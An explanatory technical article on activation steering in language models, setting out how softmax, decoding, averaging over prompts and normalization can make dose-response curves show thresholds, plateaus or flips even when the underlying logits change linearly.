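# What saturation and thresholds in activation dose-response curves reveal about how language models read their representations

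## Moving an activation and plotting the response

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shifted the internal activations of Meta's Llama 2 13B by increasing amounts along one direction, and the model gave later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper. Such experiments are part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A researcher takes a vector that the network computes partway through its run, moves it by a chosen amount, lets the rest of the network run on the altered vector, and records the output. Repeating this for many amounts gives a dose-response curve, with the size of the displacement (the dose) on the horizontal axis and a measure of the effect on the vertical axis.

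These curves are rarely straight lines. Some stay flat and then jump, while others climb and then level off. Researchers have taken these shapes as evidence about the parts of the network that use the moved vector, but quite different causes can produce the same curve.

### The residual stream and the push

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers for each token and update it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the stream. Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information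 from one token's position to another, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

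p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Much of this research rests on the hypothesis that a concept, such as politeness or year of birth, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To find one, researchers often average the activations over texts that show the property, do the same for texts that lack it, and subtract. Heinzerling and Inui instead used a regression that looks for directions predictive of the year the model will give. Steering then adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

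h → h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is the direction, and α is the coefficient. The formula does not specify where to add v. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) add the same v at every position of the prompt, while other researchers add it only at the last position, or at every layer. Experiments that use the same α but add v at different sets of positions or layers therefore give the model different doses.

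Any later component whose behaviour depends on h is a reader of h. "Reading" means nothing more than this dependence. In the simplest case the reader takes a dot product with a fixed vector w, and after the push it gets

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

This is a straight line in α with slope w·v. If a reader computes only this projection and its output is plotted directly, the curve cannot plateau or flip. Any bend must therefore come from a normalization step before the projection (which Elhage and colleagues set aside for simplicity), a nonlinear function after it, later layers, the softmax, or how the researcher scores the output.

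### Shapes

The table gives made-up responses, on a scale from 0 to 100, at seven doses.

| Shape | Dose 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 8 | 23 | 50 | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Early plateau | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Late plateau | 0 | 40 | 65 | 75 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Staircase | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
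| Flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverted U | 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

A sigmoid curve rises slowly, then steeply around a midpoint, then slowly again. A plateau is a range of doses over which the response hardly changes. An early plateau ends at a threshold, the dose at which the response begins to change quickly. A late plateau is called saturation, because raising the dose further has little effect. A staircase alternates plateaus with jumps, and a flip is a single jump from one output to another over a very small change in dose.

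All of these occur in practice, and the spacing of the doses partly determines which one a researcher sees. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered the small model GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm text and scored the result with a separate classifier. The probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 between strengths 0.01 and 0.02. The sweep had only five strengths and none between those two, so the results fit a steep sigmoid as well as they fit a flip.

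Summarizing a curve as one number loses even more information. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures how steerable a model is by the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve, which is a reasonable way to compare many datasets. But the straight line and the staircase in the table have exactly the same fitted slope, 15 per unit of dose. A reading at a single dose is even less informative. If one curve lies below another at dose 3, it may start later but reach the same height, or it may start at the same place and never get as high. Pharmacologists distinguish potency (how small a dose is enough) from efficacy (how large the effect can get), and they locate a curve by its midpoint, the dose that gives half the full effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this vocabulary to models steered both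 in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the effect in the agent setting to the effect in chat ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the dose, so a reading at one dose can suggest that the agent setting suppresses steering almost entirely or that it amplifies it slightly.

### Units of dose

The raw coefficient α is the easiest dose to report, but it is also the hardest to compare because its meaning depends on the length of v and the size of the activations in that model at that layer. The highest doses in Pinto's sweeps range from 13 to 4,096. In Gemma-3-12B, the midpoint (the dose that produces half the full effect) fell from about 2,320 in chat to 1,434 in the agent setting, and in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. The first drop is about seventy times larger in raw units, but in both models the agent midpoint was a little over 60%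 of the chat midpoint.

One remedy is to express the push as a share of the activation's norm, that is, its length:

g = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

In Jeong's experiments, a strength of 0.02 means adding a vector 2% as long as the residual stream activation. Jeong does this at every layer, so the displacements add up. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) instead scales the vector by the average activation norm at the layer. This makes strengths comparable across layers but not across tokens, since a token with a short activation gets a relatively larger push. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that adding a fixed vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and that how far the direction turns depends on where the activation initially pointed.

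The third unit is the angle of that turn. If v is orthogonal to h, the push and the original activation are the two short sides of a right triangle, and the angle between the old and new activations is arctan g. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, pushed along the output vectors of single neurons and found that this geometry held to two decimal places across six architectures. A push half as long as the activation turns it by 27°, an equally long one by 45°, one twice as long by 63°, and one ten times as long by 84°. No push reaches 90°. A response proportional to the angle would therefore level off when plotted against the coefficient, entirely because of the choice of axis.

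To control the angle directly, researchers rotate the activation instead of adding to it:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here a is the original activation and d is a unit vector orthogonal to it. (If the direction of interest is not orthogonal to a, one first subtracts the part along a and rescales the rest to unit length.) Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the rotated activation has the same length as a. At 0° it is a, at 90° it points along d, and at 180° it is −a, which adding any multiple of d to a cannot reach. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use this rotation to separate the effects of direction from those of size. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, write the same path as a circle around the origin. They first tried straight lines, but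 at the far ends the activation becomes so long that, in models that normalize what each layer adds, a block of layers does little except add a constant.

The dose at which a model's output becomes incoherent can also depend on whether the researcher holds the norm fixed. Across seven models, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the concepts they tested are encoded almost entirely in the activation's direction, since simple classifiers did about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals. But under strong rotation, letting the norm grow a little cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

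The word "angle" also means different things in different papers. *Angular Steering* (2025) turns only the part of the activation in a chosen plane, so a 90° turn there may turn the whole vector by a much smaller angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) puts several methods on a shared scale from 0° to 180° but varies the additive method by a coefficient from −10 to 10.

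### Measures of response

The vertical axis involves just as many choices. The logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, is the measure closest to the model's own arithmetic. It equals the log-odds between the two answers and has no upper or lower limit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, class it as linear and continuous, whereas probability is not linear and right-or-wrong scores are discrete. Probability has a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1, so it must flatten near either end even where the log-odds keep changing. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same intervention on GPT-2 XL made one token position stand out by a ratio of 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference.

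When the answer is a number, such as a year, an age or a population, one can also plot the expected value, which is the average of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities. If a model puts 70% on 1902 and 30% on 1955, the expected value is about 1918, a year the model may never give. As probability shifts from 1902 to 1955, the expected value moves smoothly through the years in between, while the most probable answer stays at 1902 and then switches to 1955. The same run could therefore suggest that the model reads the activation gradually or that it applies a threshold, depending on which measure is plotted.

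Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that recording only a model's answers can miss changes in the underlying probabilities. The probability of the relevant words can rise many times over and still be too low for them to appear in a sample, so the curve looks flat. To measure a concept's presence, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength, had another model label whether each completion showed the concept, and averaged the labels. The resulting curves were mostly sigmoidal, but the probabilities of single words related to the concept mostly rose and then fell. The same push can therefore produce a sigmoid for a concept and an inverted U for a word that expresses it.

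A rate scored by a judge, like a probability, cannot exceed 1. When *They Infer What You Meant* steered a Qwen model towards simply acknowledging a message, the share of replies judged suitable rose from 0.65 to 0.82 to 0.98 at coefficients 0, 0.5 and 1.0. It could barely rise further, and at 1.5 the text became incoherent. Loss of coherence can also make a curve fall. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the score for a personality trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence dropped steeply throughout. The trait score may have declined only because there was no longer a sensible answer to score, not because any part of the model that reads the trait had reversed its response.

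The last option is to measure the response inside the model, before the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate an activation at an early layer and measure the straight-line distance between the disturbed and undisturbed residual stream vectors at the second-to-last layer. They report a plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which that distance exceeds a set level, typically half of the maximum reached along the less responsive of two directions. Softmax cannot have caused a flat stretch in such a curve, because the measurement comes before it. However, a large distance may have little effect on the model's answer.

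### From the shape to the reader

A response that stays flat up to some dose and then jumps may have causes other than a reader that does not respond to small displacements and switches on past a threshold. Heinzerling and Inui suggested that the jumps and plateaus in their own results come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and from numerals that are frequent in its training text, though they also took the pattern as a sign that activation space is not linear along the direction. Finlayson and colleagues attributed such jumps to the later layers, which in their account draw activations into separate basins, so that steering works by moving an activation across the boundary between two of them.

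The difficulty is that the plotted response is a composition of functions:

response = M(softmax(W · N(F(h + αv))))

F stands for the remaining layers, N for the final normalization, W for the output matrix and M for whatever the researcher does with the probabilities. Any of these except W can bend the curve, and several can do so at once. There are six main candidate explanations:

- Output stage: the logits change gradually, and softmax, the selection of a single answer or the averaging over prompts turns that change into a sigmoid or a jump.
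- Normalization: the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so that very large pushes along v all lead to nearly the same input.
- Path geometry: the model represents ordered values along a curve, and a straight push cuts across it, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), where straight paths made the output jump between non-adjacent values.
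- Nonlinear layers: the layers after the push damp small displacements around the activations that ordinary text produces, and stop damping them once the displacement is large enough.
- Competition: the displaced feature favours one output and other features favour another, so the output changes only when the first outweighs the rest.
- Range clamping: the model keeps a numeric answer within values it treats as plausible for the quantity in question, however far the push goes.

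## How softmax, decoding and averaging produce sigmoids and flips

Suppose every token's logit changes linearly with the coefficient α, with no layer damping small displacements and no reader applying a threshold. The plotted curve can still start flat, jump, climb in steps or level off, because softmax, the decoding rule that picks a token, and the averaging over prompts all come after the logits. This explanation assumes less about the network than any of the other five, so it is the first to rule out.

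### Two tokens

A model has to answer "yes" or "no", and the push raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2 per unit of α:

log(p_yes / p_no) = −4 + 2α

For two tokens, softmax reduces to the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), where L is the log-odds. The last row of the table shows greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "yes" | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
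| Probability of "yes" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Greedy answer | no | no | tie | yes | yes |

Each step in α adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first step raises the probability by 0.10 and the second by 0.38. The slope of the probability curve is 2p(1 − p), which is about 14 times as large at α = 2 as at α = 0. Under greedy decoding, the answer stays the same until α = 2 and then flips. Every push here has its full effect on the logits, but someone who saw only the answers might well conclude that some part of the model doesn't respond to small pushes.

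The answer flips at α = 2, which is the initial log-odds against "yes" (4) divided by the slope (2). If another prompt starts at −8 instead of −4, its answer flips at α = 4 with the same reader. A late threshold may therefore mean only that the model was more confident at the start.

Sampling at a temperature T produces a curve between the sigmoid and the flip. It divides all logits by T before softmax, so the slope of the log-odds becomes 2/T. At T = 1, the probability of "yes" rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 units of α. At T = 0.1, the same rise takes 0.22 units, so a sweep in whole units would record a flip. Longer answers also make the curve steeper, because the log-odds between two whole answers are a sum over their tokens. If a push shifts the log-odds by 0.2 per unit of α at each of 20 tokens, it shifts the log-odds between the answers by 4 per unit.

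### A staircase from straight lines

With more than two candidates, straight lines can produce a staircase. Suppose a model is giving a year, and each of four years is a single token with these scores:

- "1902": 4
- "1929": 2.5 + 0.5α
- "1957": 2 + α
- "2012": −3 + 2α

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 1902 | 1902 | tie | 1957 | 1957 | tie | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 |
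| Probability of "1929" | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Expected value | 1912 | 1920 | 1931 | 1945 | 1961 | 1979 | 1995 | 2005 | 2009 |

The greedy answer changes from "1902" to "1957" at α = 2 and from "1957" to "2012" at α = 5, but it is never "1929". When "1902" and "1957" tie at a score of 4, "1929" has 3.5, and by the time it overtakes "1902" at α = 3, "1957" is already at 5. Skipping "1929" doesn't show that the model has no representation of that year, since about 23 of 100 answers sampled at α = 2 would be "1929".

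Above α = 5 the answer stays at 2012 because none of the other lines is as steep. A researcher could mistake this plateau for range clamping, but nothing in the example depends on which years are plausible. If the list of candidates included a fifth token, "2090", with a score of −12 + 3α, the answer would change again at α = 9, beyond the end of the table.

If every token's logit is linear in the dose α, greedy decoding picks the token whose line is highest at that dose. As α increases, the highest line can only be overtaken by a steeper one, so each token wins over at most one range of doses. If a single-token answer changes from 1902 to 1957 and back to 1902 as α increases, at least one logit is not linear in α. The staircases that Heinzerling and Inui measured in real models may have additional causes.

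The two switches don't appear in the expected value in the last row. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) use this kind of readout in *Stories in Space*. After each sentence of a story, they ask a model to rate how happy or sad the story is from 0 to 10, and average the eleven possible ratings, weighting each by its probability.

### Bumps for single tokens, sigmoids for concepts

The probability of "1929" rises and then falls although its score only ever rises. To see why, write s_z for the slope of token z's logit and s̄ for the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Then

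d log p_z / dα = s_z − s̄(α)

A token gains probability as long as its slope is above the average. But the push moves probability towards the steeper tokens, so the average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of the slopes. It eventually passes every slope except the steepest. In the example, it passes the slope of "1929" just before α = 2 and the slope of "1957" a little before α = 4, so their probabilities peak at those doses.

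Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result of this form for a simplified language model. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping concepts and assume that each context contains tokens of only one concept. Each token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. The model assigns a freely chosen vector to each context and multiplies it by an output matrix, with no attention, MLP layers or normalization. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the data's probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between a set P of contexts that show the target concept and an equally large set N that don't.

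In this model every logit is linear in α. Apart from a constant that all tokens share and softmax ignores, the slope for token z is

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over P − average of log p(z | c) over N

which measures how much likelier the token is after contexts that show the concept. The theorem for single tokens then has three parts. Any token whose M is neither the largest nor the smallest in the vocabulary rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens of the target concept peak at higher doses than other tokens. And target tokens with the largest M keep rising, until at very high doses the tokens with the largest M hold all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful middle range of doses, where the model already favours words of the target concept but hasn't yet collapsed onto a few of them.

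Their theorem for whole concepts concerns the average change in probability over all tokens of a concept C:

Δp(C | α) = (1 / 2|C|) · (tanh((ν(α) + r) / 2) − r′)

Here |C| is the number of tokens in the concept, r and r′ are constants, and ν is a function of the dose. All three depend on the context and the concept. The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled logistic function, and any probability whatever equals (1 + tanh(L/2)) / 2, where L is its log-odds. The tanh is therefore not much of a restriction in itself, since everything depends on how ν changes with α. The more informative part of the theorem concerns direction. The target concept gains probability at every dose. A concept whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary loses it at every dose. A concept that contains neither the largest nor the smallest M ends up with zero probability for very large pushes in either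 direction. (The text around the theorem describes this last case as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula gives zero.)

A concept's log-odds ν can curve even when every logit is linear, because the concept pools tokens with different slopes. In the staircase example, the log-odds of getting 1957 or 2012 rather than one of the two earlier years rise by 1.8 between α = 0 and 2 but by 2.9 between 6 and 8. Replotting a curve in log-odds is therefore a reliable test for linearity only when it compares two individual tokens.

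The tanh shape had appeared in work before 2026. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derived a lower bound on a behaviour score, and this bound follows a tanh in the steering coefficient up to a maximum dose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by von Rütte and others from the same year that observed a tanh trend in practice.

Cross-entropy, the average penalty a model incurs for predicting text badly, grows in proportion to α² when α is small. The coefficient is half the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Because there is no linear term, a plot of cross-entropy against dose starts flat even in a model without nonlinear layers. The same is true of any smooth measure that has its minimum at dose zero.

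To test the theory, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, towards 12 concepts such as joy, lying and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 that didn't, and usually added it at a middle layer. For the single-token theorem, they took the eight most probable tokens at α = 200 and plotted their probabilities against α. Most of the probabilities rose and then fell. A few kept rising, and the tokens for those few were usually related to the concept ("algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics).

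The theory and experiments agree less well on which tokens end up most probable. The theory predicts the tokens with the largest M, which held when the researchers steered the final layer but generally not when they steered intermediate layers, as expected if the layers in between are not linear. The bump therefore appears even where the simplified model's explanation of it fails, so seeing one is weak evidence that the rest of the network is linear.

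Most of the concept curves were sigmoidal, with some exceptions. The fit was worse for steering at early layers and for concepts that are harder to recognize, such as lying. In some cases punctuation marks became the most probable tokens over a range of doses, which produced degenerate text and a gap in the sigmoid. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise was a measurement error, because the judge model had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of it. The original curve could have been misread as evidence that part of the network reverses its response at moderate doses.

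### Steering and examples in the prompt

If log-odds are linear in the dose, anything else that adds to the log-odds should shift the dose at which the flip occurs by a predictable amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with examples in the prompt. Language models pick up a pattern from examples without any change to their weights (in-context learning), and they often switch to the new pattern suddenly.

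The authors describe both interventions in terms of Bayes' rule. A model holds some degree of belief in a concept c, for instance that it should answer the way a certain type of person would, as against the alternative c′. The log-odds of c after seeing a context are the log prior odds plus the log of how much better c explains the context than c′ does. Each example that fits c adds evidence for it. Steering, if a linear reader decides how strongly the concept is present, adds the same amount whatever the context contains, and so it acts like a change in the prior. With N examples in the prompt, this gives

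log-odds of c = aα + b + γN^κ

where b is the model's initial inclination, and a and γ are the strengths of the two interventions. The exponent κ is below 1 because earlier work had found that additional examples have a diminishing effect. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model switches:

N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1/κ)

In the two-token case, suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without examples, the answer flips at α = 2. Four examples add 2 to the log-odds and lower the flip point to α = 1. Sixteen examples add 4 and lower it to α = 0, so slight steering in either direction determines the answer.

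The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits and attitudes that the models don't normally express. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the questions in each set and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not count as success. The researchers tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the four parameters for each model and question set to the 725 averages from 29 of the strengths.

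For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at r = 0.98. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, where far fewer examples were enough. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the model readily expresses anyway. These correlations slightly overstate how well the fit predicts, because many of the probabilities lie on a long plateau near 1, which any rising curve with a ceiling would match, and most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths included in the fit. Predicting N*, the location of the switch, is a harder test. Predicted and measured values of N* correlated at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen.

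The equation is a logistic regression on the steering strength and a power of the number of examples, and accepting it doesn't require accepting that the model holds beliefs in any richer sense. The result matters for interpreting dose-response curves because a linear effect on log-odds was enough to predict both the sigmoid and the movement of its midpoint, without a threshold in any component that reads the representation.

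But in Llama-3.1-8B, the response followed the predicted sigmoid only for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the question sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the matching answer drifted to 0.5, or chance, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also had to find the right layer first, because steering at most other layers had no clear effect, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, it had none at all.

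In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly measured where the response to steering stops being linear. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and recorded the log-odds between the two answers as the dose grew. The curve was close to linear for small doses in either direction, then bent and finally flattened. Softmax can't have caused this plateau, because the difference between the two logits would have stayed linear if both logits had.

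Xu and colleagues attribute the bend to activations leaving the region where training placed them, so that the remaining layers can no longer process them properly. Their formula multiplies the linear effect by a factor D(α) that shrinks with distance from that region:

log-odds = (aα + β)·D(α) + b

It fits well, with R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. However, D has separate parameters for positive and negative pushes, giving the formula nine in total, and a curve this flexible would fit many smooth bends whatever their cause. Normalization would also flatten the log-odds at very large doses. The measurements show that something other than the output stage has an effect at high doses, but the good fit doesn't identify what it is.

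### Averages over prompts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages and report that it describes them better than it describes the raw data. Most published dose-response curves are also averages, and an average can have a shape that no individual prompt's curve has.

Suppose that on every prompt the response flips from 0 to 1 all at once, but at a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. Let these doses follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The average response at a given dose is then the share of prompts that have already flipped:

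| Dose | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The average over prompts is a sigmoid, although no single prompt gives an intermediate value. A logistic curve whose log-odds rise by 1.7 per unit of dose stays within one percentage point of it everywhere, so we can't tell from the average whether the model responds gradually on every prompt or always flips. The steepness of the average curve may reflect only how similar the prompts are. If the doses at which prompts flip had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, about 95% of the rise would take place between doses 3.5 and 4.5.

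A late plateau can arise in the same way if some prompts don't respond at any dose tested. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful shift in logit difference at standard strengths. If the other three quarters flipped, the average would level off at about 75%, even though no component reading the representation had saturated. A coefficient of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all prompts, but the completions at that strength were often incoherent or off-topic.

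Averaging logit differences avoids part of the problem. If the response on each prompt is a straight line, the average is a straight line with the average slope, but opposite slopes cancel. If a push raises the logit difference by 2 per unit on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 per unit on the other half, the average is flat, and a researcher would report that the model doesn't respond to the direction.

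Such reversals do occur. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which vectors that worked on average had little effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs, and some behaviours could not be steered at all. Braun looked for the reason in 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of activations used to compute a vector differed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the vector.

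Bhattarai and Alhanai confirmed the connection on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with the slope of the average logit difference. This doesn't show what happens on individual prompts, but it does mean a curve pooled over several datasets mixes steep and shallow responses.

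Variation between prompts also complicates comparisons between settings. If a change of setting only adds a constant to the log-odds, the curve should slide along the dose axis and keep its height and steepness. When Pinto compared chat with tool use, a sideways shift fitted better than a change of height in all five cases tested, and the upper limits of the fitted curves agreed to within about 0.01. But in three of the five cases, the shift at a quarter of the full response differed from the shift at three quarters, so the steepness had also changed. The push may act more or less strongly on each prompt in the new setting, or the prompts may have become more or less alike in the dose they need. Telling these explanations apart would require a separate curve for each prompt.

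### How one token commits the rest of a text

In longer outputs, a flip in one token can change everything that follows, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-3.5, without steering, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated a step-by-step answer to a question. At each position in the answer, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, let the model complete the text 30 times, and recorded the final answers.

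For one question about a film actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer for more than thirty tokens. Then the model wrote the wrong name in its first step of reasoning, and after that nearly every continuation ended with that name. In a physics question, the answer depended on whether a number began with 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). Such sudden changes occurred in 63% of answers in a task about joining letters, 43% of answers to general knowledge and science questions, and none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle. These percentages come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and may not hold for current models, but the same kind of change can occur in any model that writes one token at a time.

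A small push can change which token the model chooses at such a point. The log-odds between two tokens with probabilities of 54% and 29% are 0.62. If a push shifts them by 2 per unit of α, as in the two-token case, the greedy choice flips at α = 0.31. A judge who scores the finished answers would see no change at α = 0.3 and a completely different answer at 0.32, even though the logits at that position change linearly. A long text can contain several of these points, each with its own flip dose, and the earlier choices determine which later points the model reaches. The score for a whole text can therefore jump more than once, and can even jump back, which linear logits would rule out for a single token.

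Steering can change a model's written reasoning along with its answer. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B that separates statements the model supports from statements it opposes. Steering along this direction also changed the model's verdicts on plain facts, and its reasoning changed to match. For example, to support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". The model reasoned before answering, so it can't simply have been justifying an answer it had already written.

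In open-ended essays on controversial statements, however, the stance shifted gradually as the dose increased. The one-sentence conclusion shifted faster than the reasoning, by 0.79 per unit of the coefficient compared with 0.47. These are again averages, and some of the smoothness may come from essays that switched sides at different doses. It is also hard to separate the effect of early tokens committing the model to a stance from the effect of the push on every later token. One could test this by applying the push at a single position, then removing it and letting the model continue from the token it produced there.

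## How normalization layers level off large displacements

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the log-odds between two answers stopped growing at large doses. Softmax can't cause this, but normalization might, and nearly every transformer uses it. A normalization step rescales the activation to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer uses the residual stream, and again before the output matrix. These components therefore receive almost the same input whether the added vector is ten or a hundred times as long as the activation.

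### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The older kind of normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and a learned shift. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the same operation geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the activation that points along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation brings the rest to length √d, where d is the number of entries. RMSNorm, the typical choice in current models according to *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), leaves out the subtraction and the shift:

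RMSNorm(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ s

Here s is the learned scale vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, the activations had on average almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), even in the models with RMSNorm. So the two versions do nearly the same thing in practice.

Doubling h also doubles ‖h‖, so the normalized output stays the same, and any component that reads this output responds only to the direction of h. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned parameters.

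Each layer normalizes only its own copy of the activation, so the residual stream keeps its full length. The longer the activation in the stream, the less later layers can turn it. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10, the activation turns by 45°. The same vector turns an activation of length 100 by only about 6°.

### The saturation curve

Take a unit vector v at right angles to h, and let g = α/‖h‖ be the push as a share of the activation's length. The displaced activation h + αv has length √(‖h‖² + α²), and its component along v is α. The cosine of the angle between the displaced activation and v is therefore

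cos = α / √(‖h‖² + α²) = g / √(1 + g²)

The cosine with the original activation is 1/√(1 + g²).

| g | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with v | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cosine with the original activation | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Increasing g from 0 to 1 raises the cosine with v by 0.71, while increasing g from 4 to 8 raises it by only 0.02.

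Now suppose a reader takes a dot product with a vector w after RMSNorm (with the learned scale absorbed into w). Let a be the dot product of w with the original direction h/‖h‖, and b its dot product with v. The reader gets

√d · (a + bg) / √(1 + g²)

which levels off at √d · b. If b is zero, the reader doesn't respond to v at all, but a push along v still weakens what it gets from the original activation, to 45% at g = 2. If a and b are both positive, the response peaks at g = b/a and then declines. With a = b, it rises by 41% up to g = 1 and then falls back to where it started. A single linear reader behind a normalization step can therefore produce a late plateau or an inverted U.

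### The control window

Liu found that this geometry closely matches six real models, which shows that the output vectors of single neurons start out nearly orthogonal to the activation. The rest of the match is due to trigonometry, and the match doesn't show that the models' behaviour follows the same curve.

Liu looked for the doses at which a neuron's output vector controls the model's behaviour and the text stays coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such vector makes the model multiply when it should add. The model gives correct sums until the cosine reaches about 0.3, then switches sharply to products. The output starts to break down at about 0.75 and collapses near 0.84. A vector that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese has almost the same limits, 0.32 and 0.84. Across the behaviours tested, control required turning the activation by roughly 17° to 56°.

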